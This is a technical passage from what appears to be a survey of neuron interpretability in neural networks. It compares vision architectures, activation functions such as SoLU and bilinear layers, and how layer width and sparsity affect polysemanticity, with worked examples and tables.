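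Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong image has 0.3 and 0.4. The two values of Δ are 0.2 and −0.1, and *p* is 0.87. If the channel instead responds to both cats and cars, a picture of a cat resembles only half of the strong references. Its average similarity to them might fall to 0.4, which lowers *p* to 0.78. A person could still pick the right image every time, so the automated score may penalise polysemantic channels somewhat more than people's choices do. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate scores for how clear a unit's common theme is and how many distinct meanings it has, which would make this difference easier to see.

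The automated scores agree well with people's. Across individual units the correlation is 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human answers. On units that people hadn't judged before, it is 0.85. Across networks it is 0.98, but this is based on 14 conditions from only nine networks, since two networks appear in several settings. If those settings are the easy and hard versions of the task, part of the correlation comes from difficulty rather than architecture.

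Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more low-scoring units. The networks with the most varied scores had a distinct group of units just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. An architecture with a poor average may still have plenty of interpretable units.

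More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units on average, with a correlation of about −0.5. This accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation, and many networks differ in training as well as design. The correlation is evidence that gains in accuracy haven't made units more interpretable, but it doesn't show that an interpretable design must be inaccurate.

Layer type made a small but statistically significant difference. Units in linear layers scored highest on average, followed by those in convolutional, batch normalisation and layer normalisation layers. A network's average score therefore depends partly on how many units of each type it contains. Layer normalisation's low score fits the earlier argument about privileged bases, because in a transformer its outputs feed directly into linear maps, whereas batch normalisation usually precedes an activation function.

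Wider layers also scored higher than narrower layers in the same network. For convolutional and linear layers the correlation was 0.94, but it came from the averages of just five groups, which hide most of the variation. Later layers in convolutional networks are usually wider, and scores also rose with depth over most of a network, so depth could explain some of the effect. Widening a whole network is a different change, and it did not improve ResNet-50's scores in the tests with people.

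### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, much as a language model processes text. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, had lower human scores than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. This might suggest that convolution produces more interpretable neurons, perhaps because each channel applies the same small filter at every position.

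ConvNeXt-B casts doubt on the conclusion that convolution makes neurons more interpretable, because it is a convolutional network and it also scored below GoogLeNet. Its design borrows several elements from transformers, including layer normalisation, and these could be responsible. The low scores could also come from something else that newer networks tend to share, such as their size or training methods.

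The sampled units also differ. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* sampled vision-transformer units only from feed-forward layers, GoogLeNet units from the last layers of its blocks, and units in the other networks from convolutions, normalisation layers and block outputs. Zimmermann and colleagues say they followed this choice for vision transformers, but they describe the layers as linear layers in the attention heads. If they did sample queries, keys or values, the coordinates were arbitrary, and low scores would not show whether the feed-forward neurons are interpretable.

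So the evidence doesn't establish that either family has more interpretable neurons. A convincing test would need the controls described earlier, such as equal accuracy and a rotated baseline for each network.

### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Units compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | Unique concepts detected | ResNet, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet |
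| Zhou and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | Unique concepts per channel | VGG first |
| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | Sample from many layers | People's choices | GoogLeNet above ConvNeXt and ViT, most differences not significant |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nearly all layers | Automated choices | GoogLeNet first |
| Colin and colleagues | Sample from many layers | People's choices, matched categories | VGG-16 and ResNet-50 about equal |

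The disagreement over VGG and ResNet mostly disappears after allowing for layer width. ResNet leads only in the number of different concepts, a measure that favours its wider layer. VGG leads per channel and has the higher automated score, 89.3% against 87.4% for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues found no significant difference between people's scores for the two networks' neurons, which averaged 77.1% for VGG-16 and 76.2% for ResNet-50. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so their experiment could easily have missed a gap of 1.9 points, the difference between the automated scores.

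GoogLeNet is harder to explain because it ranks first on forced choice but below VGG on both versions of the detector count. One possible reason is that Network Dissection counts only concepts in its list, while people can recognise a pattern that nobody labelled. The measures also cover different ranges of activations. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions, while the automated score takes its strong examples from about 200 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, or less than 0.02%. A channel could be consistent over the smaller range but not the larger one. The choice of layer also matters, because a network could have unusually interpretable middle layers and an ordinary last one.

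The two measures also behave differently during training. In AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, slightly more than one pass through the data. The automated score for ResNet-50 peaked after one pass and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Network Dissection would count some of those later features as new object detectors, while the forced-choice score would fall if they were harder to recognise.

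The results also conflict on depth. The automated score rises through most of a network, but Gupta and Kumar found more polysemantic channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 than in the one before. Both results could be right, since a channel with several clear meanings can still be predictable. However, Gupta and Kumar's index has the problems described earlier, and they tested only one network, so their finding is weak evidence.

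Colin and colleagues offer a further reason for caution. ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG-16 when they compared dictionary entries instead of neurons, and its features seem to be spread over more channels. They measured the spread of a direction *d* in a layer of *n* channels by

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and ‖*d*‖₂ is the length of the vector. A direction along one channel gives 1, and one spread evenly over all channels gives 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 512 channels, directions spread evenly over about 195 and 166 channels would give these values. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and in both networks the typical dictionary entry is far from matching a single neuron.

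## Choosing the activation function

Researchers can swap a network's activation function without changing the rest of the design, so its effect on neurons is easier to isolate than the effects of most differences between image networks. The activation function also gives neurons a privileged basis. How strongly it encourages one feature per neuron depends on what it does to a feature spread over several neurons.

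### A concentrated feature and a spread-out one

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature can be concentrated on one of them, as (2, 0, 0, 0), or spread over all four, as (1, 1, 1, 1) or (1, −1, 1, −1). All three vectors have length 2.

ReLU and GELU treat each neuron separately. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). SoLU, the softmax linear unit, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

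SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*)

The softmax gives every neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1, so a neuron's output depends on all the others. A bilinear layer has no activation function and multiplies two projections of the input. The last column below assumes that both projections equal the vector in the first column.

| Before | ReLU | GELU | SoLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
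| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.94, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.85, −0.15, 0.85, −0.15) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

ReLU leaves the all-positive pattern unchanged, so it doesn't penalise a network for spreading a feature that way. It removes the negative half of the mixed pattern, but later layers can still detect the feature from what remains. GELU does nearly the same but lets a little of the negative half through. SoLU shrinks spread-out features much more. The concentrated vector keeps 71% of its length, while the all-positive pattern keeps 25% and the mixed pattern keeps 31%.

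The bilinear layer also produces a longer vector from the concentrated feature, but this matters less than it seems, because different sets of neurons can do the same job. Suppose two neurons compute *u*² and *v*² and both add to the same output. Since

*u*² + *v*² = ((*u* + *v*)/√2)² + ((*u* − *v*)/√2)²

two neurons that each mix *u* and *v* give exactly the same result for every input. ReLU neurons don't have this freedom. For *u* = 2 and *v* = 0, the unmixed ReLU neurons add up to 2 and the mixed ones to 2.83.

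### Toy comparisons

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* tests six activation functions in the small network described at the start, which compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. With ten features and five dimensions, the ReLU version again overlapped rare features, often in pairs pointing in opposite directions. GELU and the similar SiLU (also called Swish) usually put at most two features in a dimension, and one of the two dominated. Tanh behaved almost like a linear network and kept only the most important features. Sigmoid overlapped features unless they were always present, and SoLU overlapped them no matter how often they were present.

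Across informal experiments of this kind, tanh produces very little overlap, and GELU tends to produce less than ReLU when features are rare. Results for SoLU differ between experiments, and in some runs it produced less overlap as features became rarer.

This is weak evidence for choosing an activation function. The function acts on the rebuilt list of features, so the hidden dimensions aren't strictly neurons. This especially disadvantages SoLU, whose softmax makes the rebuilt features suppress one another even though their true values are independent. Tanh's good result probably also depends on the task, because all the features are between 0 and 1, which makes the negative half of tanh's range useless.

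### SoLU in language models

Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU to make features in language models line up with neurons. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), so a strong feature on one neuron keeps almost all of its value, but (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). If a network spreads an important feature thinly over many neurons, SoLU removes most of it, so training should favor putting the feature on one neuron.

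The suppression is stronger in a layer of realistic width. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) studied a SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. If one neuron has the value 4 and the others are 0, SoLU reduces the 4 to about 0.07, because the 3,071 zeros together receive most of the softmax weight. The neuron would need a value of about 8 to keep half of it.

In early tests, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues removed this cost by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function:

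*f*(*x*) = LN(SoLU(*x*))

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron's activation, then divides by the standard deviation. With LayerNorm, SoLU models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. In most cases, the loss differed by about 0.01, out of a total between 1.6 and 3. Results on other language tasks were also similar overall, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The extra computation slowed training by less than 1%.

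The SoLU and ordinary models had the same width and nearly the same loss, so neither width nor loss can explain a difference between their neurons. But only the SoLU models had the extra LayerNorm, so a difference could come from the LayerNorm instead of SoLU.

### What the raters found

Three of the researchers rated random neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

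In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. The team also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. The share that passed was about halfway between the shares for ordinary and SoLU neurons. The table uses the standard error from the section on fair comparisons and takes "halfway" as 48%.

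| Comparison | Neurons per design | Shares | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and SoLU, one size up to 40 layers | 60 | 35% and 60% | 25 points | 8.8 points |
| Ordinary and SoLU, those four sizes together | 240 | 35% and 60% | 25 points | 4.4 points |
| Ordinary and SoLU, 64 layers | 60 | 33% and 42% | 9 points | 8.8 points |
| LayerNorm only and SoLU, 16 layers | 60 | 48% and 60% | 12 points | 9.0 points |

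The gap in the smaller models is well over five standard errors when the four sizes are combined, so the random choice of neurons can't explain it. The gap at 64 layers is about one standard error (roughly 25 neurons against 20), with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +26 points. The data are therefore consistent with either no benefit or a benefit as large as in the smaller models.

Elhage and colleagues treat the weaker result at 64 layers as a real change and suggest two reasons for it. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about training deep networks may reduce SoLU's effect. But the fall in the gap from 25 points to 9 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The fall in the SoLU neurons' own share from 60% to 42% is stronger evidence, at about 2.5 standard errors. A few hundred more ratings of the largest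 model would have largely settled whether the change is real.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from SoLU. The model with only the LayerNorm was within about one and a half standard errors of both the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so LayerNorm alone might produce all of the improvement or none of it.

Two of the raters accepted about 40% of the ordinary neurons, while the third, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted only about 20%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. SoLU's benefit could therefore be larger under a stricter definition, but Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to infer much from one rater.

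SoLU helped the team find neurons they could describe. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary transformers, but in SoLU models they found early neurons that each fire on "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). A neuron in the middle layers fires on numbers that count people. Some late neurons help spell out a word in pieces. For example, one fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

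In a one-layer model, the team could check such descriptions against the weights, because each neuron affects the output almost directly. One neuron fires on base64, a way of writing data as jumbled letters and digits. As expected, its output weights raise the probability of mixed-case fragments and lower that of common English words. These are selected examples, but this one is more convincing than a list of strong activations because the neuron's inputs and outputs agree.

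### How LayerNorm brings hidden features back

The raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the network receives them after it. The table's examples are the concentrated pattern (4, 0, 0, 0), the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) and their sum. It leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
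| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1.00, −1.00, 1.00, −1.00) |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first pattern is almost nine times the largest in the second. Someone reading the first neuron's strongest examples would see only the concentrated feature. But because the second pattern's values are so small, LayerNorm divides them by a small standard deviation, which restores the pattern completely. Its largest value is then 1.00, compared with 1.73 for the first pattern, so the next layer receives both features at a similar strength.

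When a concentrated feature and a spread-out feature are both present, the spread-out one almost disappears. The network can therefore use spread-out features mainly on tokens where no neuron fires strongly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is why SoLU models have two kinds of features, some aligned with neurons and others hidden in small activations.

They tested this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples, at different levels of activation, by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, and it covered a single neuron. The team had the same impression from other neurons that seemed interpretable.

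The recovery in performance also fits the superposition hypothesis, because the models improved once they could use spread-out features again. But LayerNorm may have helped simply by correcting the scale of the activations, most of which SoLU makes very small in a wide layer. The team originally added LayerNorm for this reason and to make training easier. Elhage and colleagues seem right to call their evidence for superposition circumstantial.

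LayerNorm also changes what the raters' result means. Multiplying all of its inputs by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged, and the softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum. Apart from rounding and the small constant that prevents division by zero, that sum has no effect on the network:

LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

A network with the activation function *x* · exp(*x*) would behave identically to one with SoLU, but its neurons could have different strongest examples. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 before activation on two tokens, and another neuron has the value 8 on the second token. With *x* · exp(*x*), the first neuron's activation is 218 on both tokens. With SoLU, it is 3.79 on the first token and 0.07 on the second, so only the first token would appear among its strongest examples. Ranking by SoLU therefore favors examples on which other neurons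 have low values, and these may be easier to describe. Part of the 25-point gap could come from this ranking. Raters could test this by judging the same SoLU neurons again, with examples ranked by *x* · exp(*x*).

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that neurons whose strongest activations had a common theme would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for designs that, like SoLU, push strong activations to be monosemantic. They now consider the measure "probably not a good guide" for designing monosemantic models. SoLU's 60% is therefore best read as the share of neurons whose *strongest* activations have a common theme.

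### Other evidence on SoLU

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared SoLU and GELU by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. They trained only a linear map at the join and measured the combined model's loss. The loss should be low if the early layers' output contains the information the later layers use. The models were small, with three or four layers and up to 13 million parameters.

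Joining a SoLU model's early layers to a GELU model's later layers always reduced performance more than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity, so that GELU models carry some useful information that SoLU models lack. This would fit the hypothesis that SoLU discourages a network from storing extra features, even when overall performance is similar. But joining a GELU model to a copy of itself also reduced performance more than joining a SoLU model to its own copy, although in principle neither should reduce it at all. Some of the difference may therefore arise only because joins to GELU layers are harder to train. The experiment doesn't measure whether anyone can describe the neurons.

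Bills and colleagues report that training models with different activation functions improved their explanation scores. They scored explanations largely on passages with strong activations, so the doubt about SoLU's improvement also applies here.

SoLU has not become a common choice. *Neuron to Graph* tested its automatic descriptions on a SoLU model because the neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon and counts *Neuron to Graph*'s reliance on them as a limitation. Anyone who wants readable neurons in a large current model would have to train a SoLU version, and the only interpretability ratings at 50 billion parameters are the inconclusive ones above.

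### Bilinear layers

Another approach is to give up on single neurons and make the layer simple enough to analyse from its weights. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish or other activation function on the gate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write its hidden activations as

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Hidden unit *a* computes (*wₐ* · *x*)(*vₐ* · *x*), where *wₐ* and *vₐ* are rows of *W* and *V*. As in other gated layers, the units aren't completely arbitrary, but a researcher can describe exactly what the layer does without referring to them.

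To do this, one first chooses a direction in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises the score for the digit 5. If unit *a* contributes to that direction with weight *uₐ*, the total output in that direction is

Σₐ *uₐ*(*wₐ* · *x*)(*vₐ* · *x*) = *xᵀQx*, with *Q* = Σₐ *uₐwₐvₐᵀ*

Each entry of the matrix *Q* shows how strongly a pair of inputs interacts. The order of the two inputs doesn't matter, so one can replace *Q* with the average of *Q* and its transpose. The new matrix is symmetric and splits into eigenvectors *qᵢ* at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues *λᵢ*:

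*xᵀQx* = Σᵢ *λᵢ*(*qᵢ* · *x*)²

This is an exact rewriting of the layer's output in the chosen direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few input patterns account for most of that output.

A single unit that multiplies two inputs, *x* and *y*, has a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so the method gives the difference of squares from the earlier multiplication example, (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. If only *x* is active, with the value 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0. The unit therefore works like an AND gate for these inputs.

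Many different sets of hidden units can produce the same matrix, and so the same eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are not always easier to interpret than the units, though. In this example, "*x* times *y*" is a simpler description than a difference of two squares. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic, and that requiring them to be at right angles may make them harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

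### What the weights revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained small classifiers on images of handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The top two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When the team retrained the network from different starting weights, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones.

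These clear patterns depend partly on training. When the network was trained without random noise added to the images, the eigenvectors also gave weight to stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. The team used this pattern to design by hand changes to the edge pixels that made the network misclassify digits. This shows that the eigenvectors affect the output and reading the weights can expose a weakness.

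A task with a known answer gives a stronger test. A classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Other researchers had worked out this rule from a conventional network, but they needed the original data and a hint. A bilinear network trained on the task had one large positive eigenvalue in its weights, and the matching eigenvector computed the required similarity. The method recovered the right rule, but from a new network, so it didn't solve the original puzzle of interpreting the conventional one.

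Useful output directions are harder to identify in language models, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. One direction in a six-layer model trained on children's stories becomes active on words like "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its weights resemble the AND gate above, since a negation and a feature that predicts negative words activate it together but each have almost no effect alone. The two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predict the direction's activation with a correlation of 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large activations.

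Pearce and colleagues say they hand-picked this circuit, but they also report broader results. In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most dictionary features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. However, in one of the models, training the dictionary's autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error hardly changed. A low correlation could therefore come from a poorly trained dictionary rather than a complicated layer.

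Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues use the same kind of algebra to compare whole networks in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026). Their similarity score depends only on the function that the weights define, so it is the same whether a mechanism occupies one neuron or many. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal pictures missed this backdoor, but their score detected it and traced it to the class "9". Looking at the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly could also miss it, unless the set searched included pictures with diamonds.

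None of this makes individual neurons more interpretable. Pearce and colleagues didn't have anyone rate the hidden units, so there is no percentage to compare with SoLU's. Their results support using bilinear layers to trace a computation through the weights, but not to label individual neurons.

### The price of dropping the activation function

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual gated layers. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the children's stories with three kinds of gate, including ReGLU, which replaces SwiGLU's Swish with ReLU.

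| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less training data than the bilinear model to reach the same loss, but its slower computation cancelled this advantage. Pearce and colleagues note that faster code for SwiGLU could restore it.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to improve performance by putting a mild activation function back on the gate. With their settings it is

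*σ*(*z*) = (*z* − 0.01 sgn(*z*)) / (1 + 0.5|*z*|)

where sgn(*z*) is the sign of *z*. For moderately small *z* this is close to *z*, as in a bilinear layer, but it never exceeds 2, however large *z* becomes. On a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for the bilinear version and 86.8% for GELU.

Their test on a four-layer language model is less informative because the final losses for all five gates were between 1.902 and 1.907. The new function beat ReLU by 0.0001, and a different random seed could easily change that order. They also examined eigenvectors only in the image models, where the most important ones had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. With the activation function back in place, the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer exactly, and the match may be worse for inputs that push the gate far from zero.

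Abohwo and Mosen showed that a language model can use any of these gates at a similar loss. They didn't measure how interpretable the neurons were, so their study doesn't help in choosing a gate for interpretability.

Most deployed language models still use gated layers with an activation function. An experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that it may be possible to make these layers bilinear after training, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that bilinear layers require training a model from scratch. They started from TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters whose gates use *z* · sigmoid(*βz*) with *β* = 1. Over 120 million tokens of further training, they gradually lowered *β* to 0, which turns the function into *z*/2. This is linear, so the layers became bilinear. They then trained the model on another 280 million tokens. Its final loss was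 about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

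## Choosing the width and how many neurons may fire

With any activation function, a layer's designers choose how many neurons it has, and they can also limit how many may be non-zero on any one token. If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, both choices should affect how interpretable the neurons are, because a wider layer has more neurons for the same features, and a layer in which few neurons fire can't spread a feature over as many of them.

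### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Overlapping features share a layer's dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, which they call its capacity:

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ*·*Wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*Wᵢ*·*Wⱼ*)²

*Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities of the features in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions.

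In the first section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart, each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. Together the three features use exactly two dimensions. The other arrangement of three features, with one opposite pair and one separate feature, also uses two dimensions but divides them as ½, ½ and 1.

Training lowers the loss most by giving capacity to the features that benefit most from it. The most important features therefore tend to reach a capacity of 1, the least important stay at 0, and those in between share. To get exact results, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a small network that squares its activations, sums them and has to output Σ *vᵢxᵢ*², where *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. In this network, the amount of sharing depends on the features' kurtosis *k*, which is higher for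 rarer features. If a feature is present with probability *p* and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, *k* is 1.8/*p*. Features never need to share when *k* is 3 or less, which here means being present at least 60% of the time.

The same analysis shows what extra width does. Suppose there are *N* features and *D* neurons, and one feature is *V* times as important as each of the others. It gets a whole dimension once

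*V* ≥ (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) / ((*k* − 3)(*D* − 1) + 2(*N* − 1))

With six features that are each present 10% of the time, *k* is 18. The feature has to be about 2.1 times as important as the others if the layer has three neurons, but only 1.2 times as important if it has five.

A feature that gets a whole dimension doesn't necessarily get its own neuron. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every feature's capacity unchanged. In this network it also leaves the output unchanged, for the same reason that two squaring neurons could mix *u* and *v* freely in the previous section. The theory therefore predicts which features have to share dimensions, but not whether the others will line up with neurons.

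The number of features a neuron mixes also depends on how the sharing features are grouped. If they form opposite pairs, with each pair on its own axis, a neuron could have just two meanings. In the squaring network, the sharing features all formed one large group, so a neuron would mix many of them. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that architecture could control the size of these groups, but their evidence comes from networks with only a few features.

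### Features that share a neuron by accident

A layer with at least as many neurons as features has enough neurons to give each feature its own. But Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that two features can still end up on one neuron because of the network's random initial weights.

The model has *n* features and *m* hidden neurons, and it is trained to reproduce its input, with a penalty on the total size of its activations. At first, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Training to reproduce the input increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. A feature's largest weight therefore grows while its others fall to zero, so the feature ends up on the neuron where its weight happened to start largest.

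Any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting strongest on the same neuron, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the weaker one loses its place. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU on the output then removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

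*n*²/(4*m*)

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations over this range of widths roughly matched the formula. Doubling the width halves the expected number of polysemantic neurons, but that number falls below one only when *m* exceeds *n*²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features.

These exact numbers won't carry over to a language model. The simulated network's inputs never contain two features at once, so features with opposite signs never cancel. If they often occurred together, separating them would reduce the training loss. The simulated network's hidden neurons can also take negative values, which ReLU neurons can't.

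The penalty encourages sparse activations, which makes features line up with neurons here, but it also preserves the accidental pairs. Designers who push for sparsity could therefore get both effects. Because sharing can be accidental, researchers who want to show that a layer stores more features than it has neurons have to recover that many features from it, as Shi and colleagues point out.

### Equal loss with different neurons

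Width and sparsity don't fully determine whether neurons are interpretable, even when there are plenty of neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers at random and trained a layer of ReLU neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were active at a time. Most of their models had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

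To classify a neuron, the experimenters activated each feature separately at full strength. They called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its activation summed over all features. This test is far stricter than any in the earlier sections, and it is possible only because the experimenters know the full list of features.

Models trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those fired for most of the features.

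Developers often use a lower learning rate for larger networks, so a wide network could have fewer monosemantic neurons than a narrow one because of the learning rate alone. Comparing networks with the same loss wouldn't reveal this.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the polysemantic ones mostly had positive biases. Suppose a neuron that detects feature A has a bias of −0.3. If A contributes 0.8 to its input, the neuron fires at 0.5. If A is absent but other features contribute 0.2 through interference, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron stays at zero. Without the bias, it would fire at 0.2 on unrelated inputs.

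Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, so low that no neuron fired. Training would have stalled there, so they shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, then stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss. A penalty on activations worked about as well.

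Even these models had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the 64 numbers in the input. Models with 32 input numbers had 33, and those with 128 had 130. Together these neurons add a small, nearly linear correction to every output. If real networks behaved similarly, a layer could have mostly interpretable neurons and a fixed number of others that nobody could describe individually.

Adding neurons lowered the loss until there was about one neuron per feature. Beyond that point, the loss hardly changed and the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of all neurons fell. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised this share in the widest models.

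The extra neurons also take more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

The results have limits even within toy models. When the average number of active features reached twice the input dimension, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a harder task that required computing absolute values, the more monosemantic models had lower loss, but negative starting biases didn't reliably produce such models. All the tasks used squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy.

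### Why cross-entropy can favour sharing

The strongest objection to this approach is Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They attribute this to cross-entropy loss, which can create a very large incentive for neurons to be polysemantic, so the choice of loss matters.

Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and when it is off the network spreads its prediction evenly over 50,000 tokens. Features A and B are equally common, never occur together and are followed by different next tokens. If the neuron fires only for A, the loss is 0 on A and ln 50,000, or about 10.8, on B. If it fires for both, the network gives each of the two tokens a probability of ½, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on each. Sharing the neuron therefore lowers the average loss from about 5.4 to 0.69.

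In Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example from the first section, the gain is much smaller because only three tokens remain possible when the neuron doesn't fire. Scoring the same example by squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, removes the gain.

| Set-up | Average loss if the neuron serves A only | Average loss if it serves A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, silence leaves 50,000 tokens, cross-entropy | 5.41 | 0.69 |
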